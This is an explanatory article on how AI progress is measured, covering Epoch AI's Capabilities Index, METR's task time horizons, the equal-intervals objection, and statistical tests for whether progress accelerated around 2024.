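Suppose *a* = 1 and three successive AI models have abilities of 0, 2 and 4, so progress is steady. Here are their scores on an easy test and a hard one.

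| Ability (*θ*) | Easy test (*b* = 0) | Gain in points | Hard test (*b* = 3) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | – | 5% | – |
| 2 | 88% | 38 | 27% | 22 |
| 4 | 98% | 10 | 73% | 46 |

Progress appears to slow sharply on the easy test but to double in speed on the hard one. A fourth model with an ability of 6 would score 95% on the hard test, a gain of 22 points, so progress would then appear to slow on that test too.

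The formula also works in reverse. If *p* is the score as a fraction, then

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a*(*θ* − *b*)

The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On the easy test the log-odds are 0, 2 and 4, and on the hard test they are −3, −1 and 1. Both series rise in steps of 2, so converting to log-odds straightens both curves, and both tests show the same gains.

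### How the ECI joins benchmarks

Item response theory usually deals with single questions. Ho and colleagues apply it to whole benchmarks, using the percentage of correct answers in place of the chance of answering a question correctly, because developers often publish only total scores. This let them include many more benchmarks than they could have by studying individual questions.

Benchmarks can be linked through the models that took several of them. Suppose an old model took only the easy test in the table and scored 50%, and a new model took only the hard test and scored 73%. Those two scores alone don't show how far apart the models are. A third model took both tests and scored 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. Its ability is 2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, so the tests are 3 units apart. The old model's ability equals the easy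 test's difficulty, and the new model's is 1 unit above the hard test's. The new model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one, although they had no test in common.

This calculation assumes the slopes are known, but they can also be worked out from the scores of models that took the same tests. If the gap between two models' log-odds is twice as large on one test as on another, the first test is twice as steep.

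Real scores are noisy and never fit the formula exactly, so a computer finds the closest overall fit. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all the possible pairings. Their program starts with every ability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then calculates the score that the formula implies for each pairing. It adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the sum of the squared errors, with a mild penalty for extreme values. The program uses no release dates or compute figures, so the method doesn't assume that abilities rise steadily over time.

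Even a perfect fit doesn't determine the scale's zero or unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, because only the difference *θ* − *b* matters. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues fix the zero and unit by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which puts GPT-5 at about 2.6. The estimates hardly changed when they used other benchmarks as the anchor.

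For the public index, Epoch AI fixes the scale with two AI models instead, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale set the freezing and boiling points of water at 0 and 100. As with Celsius temperatures, ratios of ECI scores have no meaning, so GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Changing the anchors shifts or stretches the whole scale evenly, so it cannot turn a straight trend into a curved one.

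The slopes differ widely. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its level, but it stops being useful much sooner than WeirdML.

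### The equal-intervals objection

The methods described so far let researchers rank models by ability, but to find acceleration, they also need to know how far apart the models are. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI provides these distances. He writes that a claim about rates or curvature needs an interval scale, on which each additional unit always represents the same amount of improvement. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, but finishing positions in a race do not, since the runner in second place may be a stride or a lap behind the winner.

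A little algebra shows how serious the problem is. Let *S* = e^*θ* and *D* = e^*b*, and keep *a* = 1. The formula for the chance of success becomes

*S* / (*S* + *D*)

This version predicts the same scores as the original. But the three models with abilities of 0, 2 and 4 now have strengths, *S*, of 1, 7.4 and 54.6, so progress that seemed steady now seems to accelerate. The new scale is also a sensible measure of strength, because doubling *S* doubles a model's odds of success on every question. Taking the square root of *θ* instead would turn the same abilities into 0, 1.4 and 2, and progress would seem to slow. No test result can show which of the three scales is right, because they all fit the results equally well.

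Lewis compares the ECI to IQ. The makers of traditional IQ tests rank people by their scores and then assign numbers so that the results form a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. They define the steps from 100 to 115 and from 130 to 145 as equal, without measuring whether the two steps contain equal amounts of intelligence. The ECI sets its scale with a logistic curve instead of a bell curve. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two.

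Lewis accepts that swapping the logistic curve for another common one would change the details but not the broad picture. He is more troubled by the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same basic shape, differing only in position and steepness. Science questions and programming tasks may well relate to general ability in quite different ways. If each benchmark's curve could have its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models.

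If the assumption about shape is wrong, the ECI could show AI progress accelerating when it is actually slowing. This could happen if each new generation of benchmarks spreads out the best models more than the last, because the fitted slopes reliably correct for that difference only if the assumption holds. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Many of them also test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, at which reasoning models are particularly good. He suspects that the change of tests produced part of the acceleration that the ECI shows in 2024, though he grants that the newer benchmarks may simply be steeper and the index may have corrected for this properly.

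Doing well on benchmarks is also different from being capable in a wider sense. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter more than all the progress before it. A system that looks for scientific breakthroughs could be transformative even at a 1% success rate. Equal steps in the odds of answering test questions correctly could therefore bring very unequal gains in usefulness for both purposes.

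### How far the replies go

One reply is that the method predicts scores it was not fitted to. Ho and colleagues tested this with cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the formula to most of the scores and comparing its predictions with the rest. The logistic curve accounted for about 86% of the variation in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did just as well.

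That is good evidence that models differ along something like a single dimension of ability, and that the index captures it. It is not evidence for equal intervals, because the scale of strengths, *S*, would do equally well on the same test. The success of the straight line confirms that the data can't identify the true curve, but it also suggests that the choice of curve matters little. The two curves differ most near 0% and 100%, and most models have taken at least a few benchmarks on which they score in the middle.

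A harder test is to predict a measure from outside the index. Ho and colleagues used the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models with time horizons published by the research organisation METR and tested it on the remaining 40%. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, accounted for 75% on its own, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

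Combining benchmarks is clearly better than relying on a typical single one. But the ECI correlates with the logarithm of the time horizon. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index was launched. A straight line on the ECI and an exponential curve in hours therefore describe the same progress, and the correlation between them can't determine which scale has equal intervals.

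Scales built in different ways can also be checked against each other. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon with two new indexes, one built from individual questions in several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML. On every measure except the WeirdML index, progress sped up when reasoning models arrived.

The agreement is reassuring, but the scales are less independent than they look. The mathematics index uses the same logistic formula as the ECI and draws largely on benchmarks that the ECI also includes. METR also fits logistic curves to its results. Lewis argues that METR's short tasks separate models less sharply than its long ones, so the time horizon and the ECI may both bend upwards where a newer set of tests replaces an older one. This shared flaw would then explain why they agree.

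WeirdML is a single benchmark, so it avoids the problem of joining old tests to new ones. It shows no speed-up, which fits Lewis's suspicion. But Epoch AI suggests another explanation, that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers have not trained them for those conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace is hard to detect. Its result is a reason for caution about how general the speed-up was, but it is too weak to show that the speed-up wasn't real.

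Epoch AI claims that the ECI is linear in the sense that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. People's impressions, which are a rough check on this claim, don't fit it well. On the paper's scale, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 about 1.0, yet many people found the later step less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that several notable releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the change seem gradual, and that the estimate for GPT-3 rests on very little data. Lewis gives a simpler explanation, that nothing in the method guarantees equal distances will feel equal.

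The most useful reply, to my mind's eye of a chart with a bend in it, does not need exactly equal intervals.

If the yearly gain in ECI points doubles, progress has sped up unless a point near the top of the scale represents at most half as much ability as a point lower down. If the scale is stretched by only a fifth, so that points near the top represent somewhat less ability, a doubling still shows acceleration, but a 15% rise does not. The actual amount of stretch is unknown, so this reasoning is more useful for questioning claims based on small increases than for proving that large increases reflect real acceleration.

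### Choosing the benchmarks

The ECI measures ability at whatever its benchmarks test. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, and it has added older ones to extend the range of difficulty. It leaves out rankings based on head-to-head contests because the formula needs scores between 0 and 1. The index used 41 benchmarks in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index, funded the original paper, but Epoch AI runs the index independently.

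Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. To test how much the choice of benchmarks matters, they dropped some at random and repeated the fit 100 times. The median yearly gain was almost identical to the original, and 95% of the results were within about 22% of it, so no small group of benchmarks drives the result. This test can't detect a bias across the whole collection, because the random subsets would tend to keep any lean towards mathematics and reasoning.

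A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models do better than their overall ability implies on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tend to do the reverse. Adding more programming tests would therefore move Claude models up the index without any change in the models. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would also affect the index, because the method would give its questions twice the weight.

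Very hard benchmarks cause a different problem. When almost every model scores near zero, the data lie on the flat part of the curve, and the fit can't distinguish a hard test from an extremely hard one. Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. It also refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, so a benchmark published in 2026 can slightly change the ECI of a model from 2023.

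### Early models and error bars

Data are scarcest for the early years, which a long trend needs. Ho and colleagues had only a handful of models from 2019 to 2023, too few to link the older benchmarks reliably, so they began their main analysis in 2023. Including the earlier results lowered the average yearly gain by about a quarter. For its April 2026 report, Epoch AI added one earlier point, for GPT-3.5 in March 2022. In an analysis of data from September 2026, Epoch AI left out everything before January 2023.

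The public index therefore has no error bars for models from before 2023, but the error bars for models from early 2023 give an idea of how wide they would be. The table shows 90% credible intervals, the ranges that have a 90% chance of containing a model's true ECI if the method's assumptions hold.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | February 2023 | 96.0 | 85.6–103.4 | 17.8 |
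| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | 9.3 |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | April 2023 | 54.3 | 32.6–71.8 | 39.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 | 2.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 6.4 |

The anchors explain part of this pattern. Epoch AI fixes the values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so those two models have no error bars, and the intervals for other models tend to widen with distance from them. That is why Claude Fable 5 has a wider interval than GPT-5.1. Models from before 2023 would mostly be far below the anchors and share few scores with later models, so their intervals would probably be at least as wide as those of early 2023 models.

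Wide intervals around early models' scores make acceleration harder to detect. The best estimate of the gain from GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is 3.8 points, but given the interval for GPT-4, the gain could have been anywhere from zero to about 9 points.

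## Measuring progress by the length of tasks AI can finish

METR's time horizon measures AI ability in minutes and hours, which are more familiar units than points on the ECI. A model with a time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person an hour. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method and found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 7 months since 2019.

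### How METR calculates a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks of very different lengths. Ninety-seven came from HCAST, a collection of problems in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity that take people between a minute and about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of eight-hour machine-learning projects. METR wrote the other 66, which take less than a minute. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes about 3 seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data between formats takes 56 minutes.

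Skilled people then did the tasks while being timed. METR's own staff timed the shortest tasks, and contractors with about five years' experience did most of the longer ones, with bonuses for finishing and for beating each other's times. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes 2 hours, the geometric mean is 60 minutes, which is twice the shorter time and half the longer one. The researchers themselves estimated the times for 21 tasks.

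AI agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them run commands and see the results, attempt the same tasks. In the 2025 study, each agent tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure. For tasks with a graded score, METR set the pass mark at roughly the score people had achieved.

METR then fits a curve to each agent's results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, the chance of success is

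*p* = σ(*β*(ln *h* − ln *t*))

where *σ* is the logistic function and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. This is the item response model again, with ln *h* as the ability and ln *t* as the difficulty. But the ECI estimates difficulty from the scores of AI models, while METR fixes it in advance from human times.

Suppose an agent tries ten tasks of each of five lengths, once each.

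| Human time | Successes out of 10 | Success rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 8 | 81% |
| 30 minutes | 7 | 68% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 32% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 19% |

A computer searches for the values of *h* and *β* that make these successes and failures most probable, and finds that *h* is 60 minutes and *β* is about 1.06. The 80% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 0.8. The log-odds are then ln 4, or 1.39, so ln *h* − ln *t* must equal 1.39/1.06, or 1.31, which makes *t* about 16 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 study, had similar horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 minutes at 80%.

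The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, but it is often misread as the length of time an agent can work by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

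### From a 7-month doubling to a faster one

Kwa and colleagues measured 13 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The 50% horizon doubled every 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon, which sets a stricter standard of success, was shorter but doubled at nearly the same rate, every 213 days.

There were already signs of a speed-up. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lay above the long-run line, and the doubling time for 2024 models alone was 104 days. Kwa and colleagues wrote that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, but that they could hardly distinguish this from noise. Their exploratory work had included only nine models, all from 2023 and 2024, and the error bars were very wide. Partly to fix this, they wrote the shortest tasks so that they could measure older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, which failed every task longer than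 a minute.

Estimates of the doubling time for a single year can differ widely. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. These estimates also show acceleration, but the 2024 figure is nearly twice the one Kwa and colleagues calculated.

*Time Horizon 1.1* reports that METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 by adding 73 and removing 15. METR also revised 53 others that had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or poor time estimates. The number of tasks of eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR then measured 14 models again and compared the trends on the old and new tasks. The last column of the table shows yearly growth, calculated as 2 to the power of 365/*d*, where *d* is the doubling time in days.

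| Task set | Models released | Doubling time in days | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | since 2019 | 195.8 | 162–223 | 3.6 times |
| Original | since 2023 | 165.3 | 129–211 | 4.6 times |
| Original | since 2024 | 108.9 | – | 10 times |
| Enlarged | since 2019 | 196.5 | – | 3.6 times |
| Enlarged | since 2023 | 130.8 | 107–161 | 6.9 times |
| Enlarged | since 2024 | 88.6 | – | 17 times |

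Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in yearly growth. Halving the doubling time, from 7 months to about 105 days, raises growth from 3.3 times a year to about 11 times. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, describes a change from about 3 times a year before 2024 to about 10 times.

On both sets of tasks, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date gets later, which fits the speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024. But METR's intervals account for chance in which tasks it chose and how each attempt turned out, not in which few models set records in a short period.

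The near-identical results since 2019 are less reassuring than they look, because the two lines share their first three points. METR did not test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new tasks, so the combined series uses their old estimates. The trend did change among the models METR retested. The estimate for the first GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released 32 months later, rose from 289 minutes to 320. These new estimates shortened the implied doubling time between the two models from 5.6 months to 5.0.

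METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty and so measure a slightly different trend. It considers the new set better overall, and the new doubling time since 2023 is within the old interval. In March 2026 it corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had affected its measurements, so the January figures are not exact to the day. The evidence for a faster pace since 2024 is decent, but the difference between 89 and 109 days is not very reliable.

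### The ceiling of the task set

A fitted curve can locate the 50% point only if the agent fails a fair number of tasks. If the agent in the worked example solved all fifty, any horizon far above four hours would fit the results about equally well.

The best models METR had tested were close to this point by early 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Five weeks later, METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, already half of that. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or roughly 11 to 16 months of progress at the rates METR had calculated in January.

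In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

The ceiling hides even a sharp speedup or slowdown in progress among the most capable models, where people most want to know the pace. A model with a true horizon of 30 hours and another with a true horizon of 120 hours would both solve nearly every task, although the second is two doublings ahead.

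METR also knows least about the difficulty of long tasks. People had successfully completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated how long the other 26 would take people. Timing people on long tasks is expensive, since several skilled people may each have to spend days on a single task. METR has limited staff and doesn't measure every model. At the time of the May update, it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. If it misses a record-breaking model, the frontier looks flat for a while and then appears to jump.

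### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published a new set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to the report's full title, these capabilities, which are relevant to the research and development of AI itself, are also getting harder to measure. The report presents a new index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon, and includes diagnostics of the horizon estimates and robustness checks.

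Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than any in the original set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. According to the report, the length of task that models can finish still doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

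A rough calculation supports a figure of that size. Going from the 59 minutes of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to a 40-hour week takes 5.3 doublings. At the original pace of 212 days per doubling, that would have taken until spring 2028. It took at most 21 months, or about 4 months per doubling. The two measurements use different tasks, so this is only a sanity check, but the gap between 2026 and 2028 is large.

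The November doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it is not evidence that progress has sped up again since 2024. If the doubling time has held steady, growth since the speed-up has been exponential at a constant rate. Some news reports attribute a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, but the 2025 paper gave seven months. Anyone who starts from four months will conclude that almost nothing has changed.

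METR also added open-ended tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

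Models were improving at this kind of work too. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, and those from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". Verbal grades at only two dates show progress, but not whether it sped up. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks without a checkable answer to remain hard to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticized narrow tests, welcomed the more creative tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

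### Errors in the human times

Every time horizon depends on how long people took to do the tasks, which varies a great deal from person to person. In one experiment, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real programming problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers because they first had to learn how the software worked. The time horizon is therefore closer to what a new hire could do in the stated time than to what an experienced colleague could.

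Errors of this kind affect the measured doubling time only if they differ between short and long tasks. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon doubles, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without changing slope. If only the long tasks' times are twice as long as they should be, the latest models' horizons double, but early models' horizons stay the same because those models fail the long tasks. If there were really four doublings in two years, the chart would then show five, and the measured doubling time would be 4.8 months instead of 6.

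Kwa and colleagues found such a case when they applied their method to the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Annotators had estimated how long its problems take humans, and they underestimated the easiest ones the most. The doubling time was about 70 days, compared with 104 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much uncertainty in METR's human completion times affects its results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were less certain. An error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because METR's averages leave out the people who would have needed longer.

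ErnestScribbler could not test one possible bias, that the people who attempted harder tasks were also better at them. If so, the times for hard tasks are too short, METR has underestimated the newest models, and the true pace is faster than the chart shows.

Even with perfect timings, making a task ten times as long does not necessarily make it harder for an AI by a fixed amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models with a flexible curve in place of METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that tasks in that range are almost equally hard for AI. Extending an AI's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Measuring tasks in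 human time seemed to solve the equal-intervals problem, but this result suggests that it does not.

The flat stretch could make steady progress look like acceleration, because a model that improves a little would cross it quickly. The best models crossed most of that range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a period that includes 2024. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later, the horizon on the enlarged task set rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling about every 3.7 months. The flat stretch can't explain this later growth, because Fithian finds the relation close to a straight line in that range.

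### From test tasks to real work

Most of METR's tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Agents' performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, since code that passes every test may still be unfit to use.

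Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how far their longer tasks were from ordinary work. They gave each task one point for each of 16 "messy" features it had, such as a novel situation or a need to coordinate in real time. The average score was 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Among HCAST tasks of the same length, each extra point lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points.

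That finding concerns the level of ability. The rate of improvement was about the same on both kinds of task. Among tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the tidier half. If real work is harder by a constant factor, METR's horizons are too long but its doubling times are right. The experiment can't show what happens on work messier than anything in the set.

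More recent tests confirm that there is a large gap between how well models do on benchmark tasks and on real work. OpenAI said in November 2026 that its models did worse on tasks from its own employees than on METR's original ones. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's daily work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

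In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that the rates differ as well. Naam used ECI scores to estimate the 80% time horizons that recent models would have on METR's tasks, then compared them with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which works out at about 12 minutes.

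The size of these ratios depends partly on how the comparison was made. Naam's longer horizons are extrapolated from another index and are well above 16 hours, the most that METR's old tasks could measure. METR also made sure that a person could do each of its tasks, while employees may ask an AI for things nobody could do. If more than a fifth of their requests are impossible, no model can reach an 80% success rate at any task length.

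A constant gap, even a 33-fold one, would leave the doubling time unchanged. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If that continues, METR's doubling times overstate the pace of progress on real work. Four months is only about one doubling on METR's trend, so it is too early to tell whether the slower growth will last.

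## Testing whether a trend has become steeper

METR's doubling times got shorter as the starting date moved later, but that alone doesn't prove that progress sped up. AI models don't improve in equal steps, so even a steady trend has stretches that look steep, and anyone who chooses the starting date after seeing the chart can easily pick one of them. To distinguish acceleration from noise, researchers fit several kinds of curve to the same scores and compare how well each one fits.

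### A line with a break in it

The simplest comparison uses two fits. One is a straight line, *y* = *a* + *bt*, where *y* is the score and *t* is the time. The other can change slope once:

*y* = *a* + *bt* + *d* × max(0, *t* − *c*)

The breakpoint, *c*, is the date at which the slope may change. Before *c*, the last term is zero and the slope is *b*. After *c*, the slope is *b* + *d*, and the two pieces meet at *c*. The slope ratio, (*b* + *d*)/*b*, measures the speed-up. A computer tries many dates for *c*, finds the best *a*, *b* and *d* for each, and keeps the date with the smallest sum of squared errors.

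The broken line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because setting *d* to zero turns it into a straight line. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for each extra parameter. A common formula is the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = *n* ln(RSS/*n*) + 2*k*

where *n* is the number of points, RSS is the sum of squared errors and *k* is the number of parameters. Lower is better. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2*k* with *k* ln *n*, which is a harsher penalty for any series of eight points or more.

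Epoch AI ran this comparison on the ECI in December 2025. It extended the index back to December 2021, which gave 149 models, and kept the 17 that had set a new record. Of 5,000 candidate dates, 8 April 2024 fit best. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, a slope ratio of 1.85.

Epoch AI didn't compare the broken line with a smooth curve. The table adds one, a parabola fitted to the same 17 scores. Its yearly gain rises gradually from about 6 points at the end of 2021 to about 16 in November 2025. The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.

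| Fit | Parameters | Typical error in points | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 3.7 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Parabola | 3 | 3.2 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Line with one break | 4 | 2.9 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The broken line does best on both criteria. Epoch AI calculates that the scores support it 13.5 times as strongly as the straight line based on the AIC gap, and 5.7 times as strongly based on the BIC gap. But the parabola also does better than the straight line, and only slightly worse than the broken line. These 17 scores are decent evidence that progress sped up, but they give little indication of whether it did so at one moment or gradually.

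Epoch AI also checked how much the result depended on particular models. It drew 2,000 new sets of points at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and fitted both lines to each set. The broken line had the better AIC in 90% of the sets and the better BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval for the slope ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, so the speed-up could have been modest or very large. The test also slightly favors the broken line, because both criteria count the breakpoint as one ordinary parameter, even though searching through thousands of dates makes a good fit by chance more likely.

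The early part of the line is the least certain. From GPT-3.5 in March 2022 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, the record rose by only 8.6 points, or about 4 a year. The fitted slope is twice that because three weaker models from December 2021 and January 2022 pull down the left end of the line. Their scores are very uncertain. The 90% interval for one of them, DeepMind's Gopher, runs from 82 to 110. If their true scores were higher, progress before 2024 was slower than 8 points a year and the later speed-up was larger. Epoch AI reports that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions.

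The estimated breakpoint, 8 April 2024, is too uncertain to tie to a particular event. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which is entirely before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. This may be because the method fits two joined lines, which can't show a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, the second line would have to start climbing months earlier to reach the new level. With METR's time horizons, the same method put the break in October 2024 and the speed-up at about 40%.

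### Predicting scores the curve has not seen

AIC and BIC are calculated from the same scores used to fit the curve. A stricter test is whether the curve predicts later scores. Suppose four successive models score 10, 12, 13 and 16. A cubic curve can pass through all four points exactly, while the best straight line misses each slightly. For the fifth model, the cubic predicts 24 and the line predicts 17.5. If the model scores 18, the cubic is off by 6 points and the line by half a point.

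Epoch AI used this kind of test, called cross-validation, in its April 2026 report. It compared eight curves on each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics questions, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | It stays the same |
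| Reasoning split | A separate line for reasoning models | It changes once, and scores may also jump |
| Broken line | Straight, or with one break if BIC prefers it | It changes at most once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | It rises, but more and more slowly |
| Parabola | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | It rises by the same amount every year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 | It rises as a power of time |
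| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | It rises by the same percentage every year |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | It becomes infinite at the date *t*₀ |

The time horizon is already on a logarithmic scale, so the exponential curve means that its doubling time shrinks by a fixed percentage each year.

The test checks how well each curve, fitted to earlier scores, predicts later ones. For the ECI, the first round uses only scores up to June 2024. The computer fits each curve to them, predicts the scores of models released over the following six months and calculates the typical error. It then adds the next model to the data and repeats the process until no models remain. The test selects the curve with the smallest average error. Researchers call this method an expanding window. The test starts in January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January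 2025 for WeirdML V2, so that every curve has at least four or five points to begin with.

Epoch AI also calculated the errors for the next model alone and for windows of 3, 9 and 12 months, but it had chosen six months as its main test in advance. Choosing beforehand prevents researchers from picking the window that gives the answer they like. A longer window is a harder test of forecasting, but it leaves fewer predictions to check when the history is this short.

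More frequent releases can make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. Suppose a company's research advances by one point a month and it releases a model once a year. Its best public model is, on average, six points behind its research. If it switches to a release every two months, the average lag falls to one point. Public models therefore gain an extra five points during the switch, although the research hasn't sped up.

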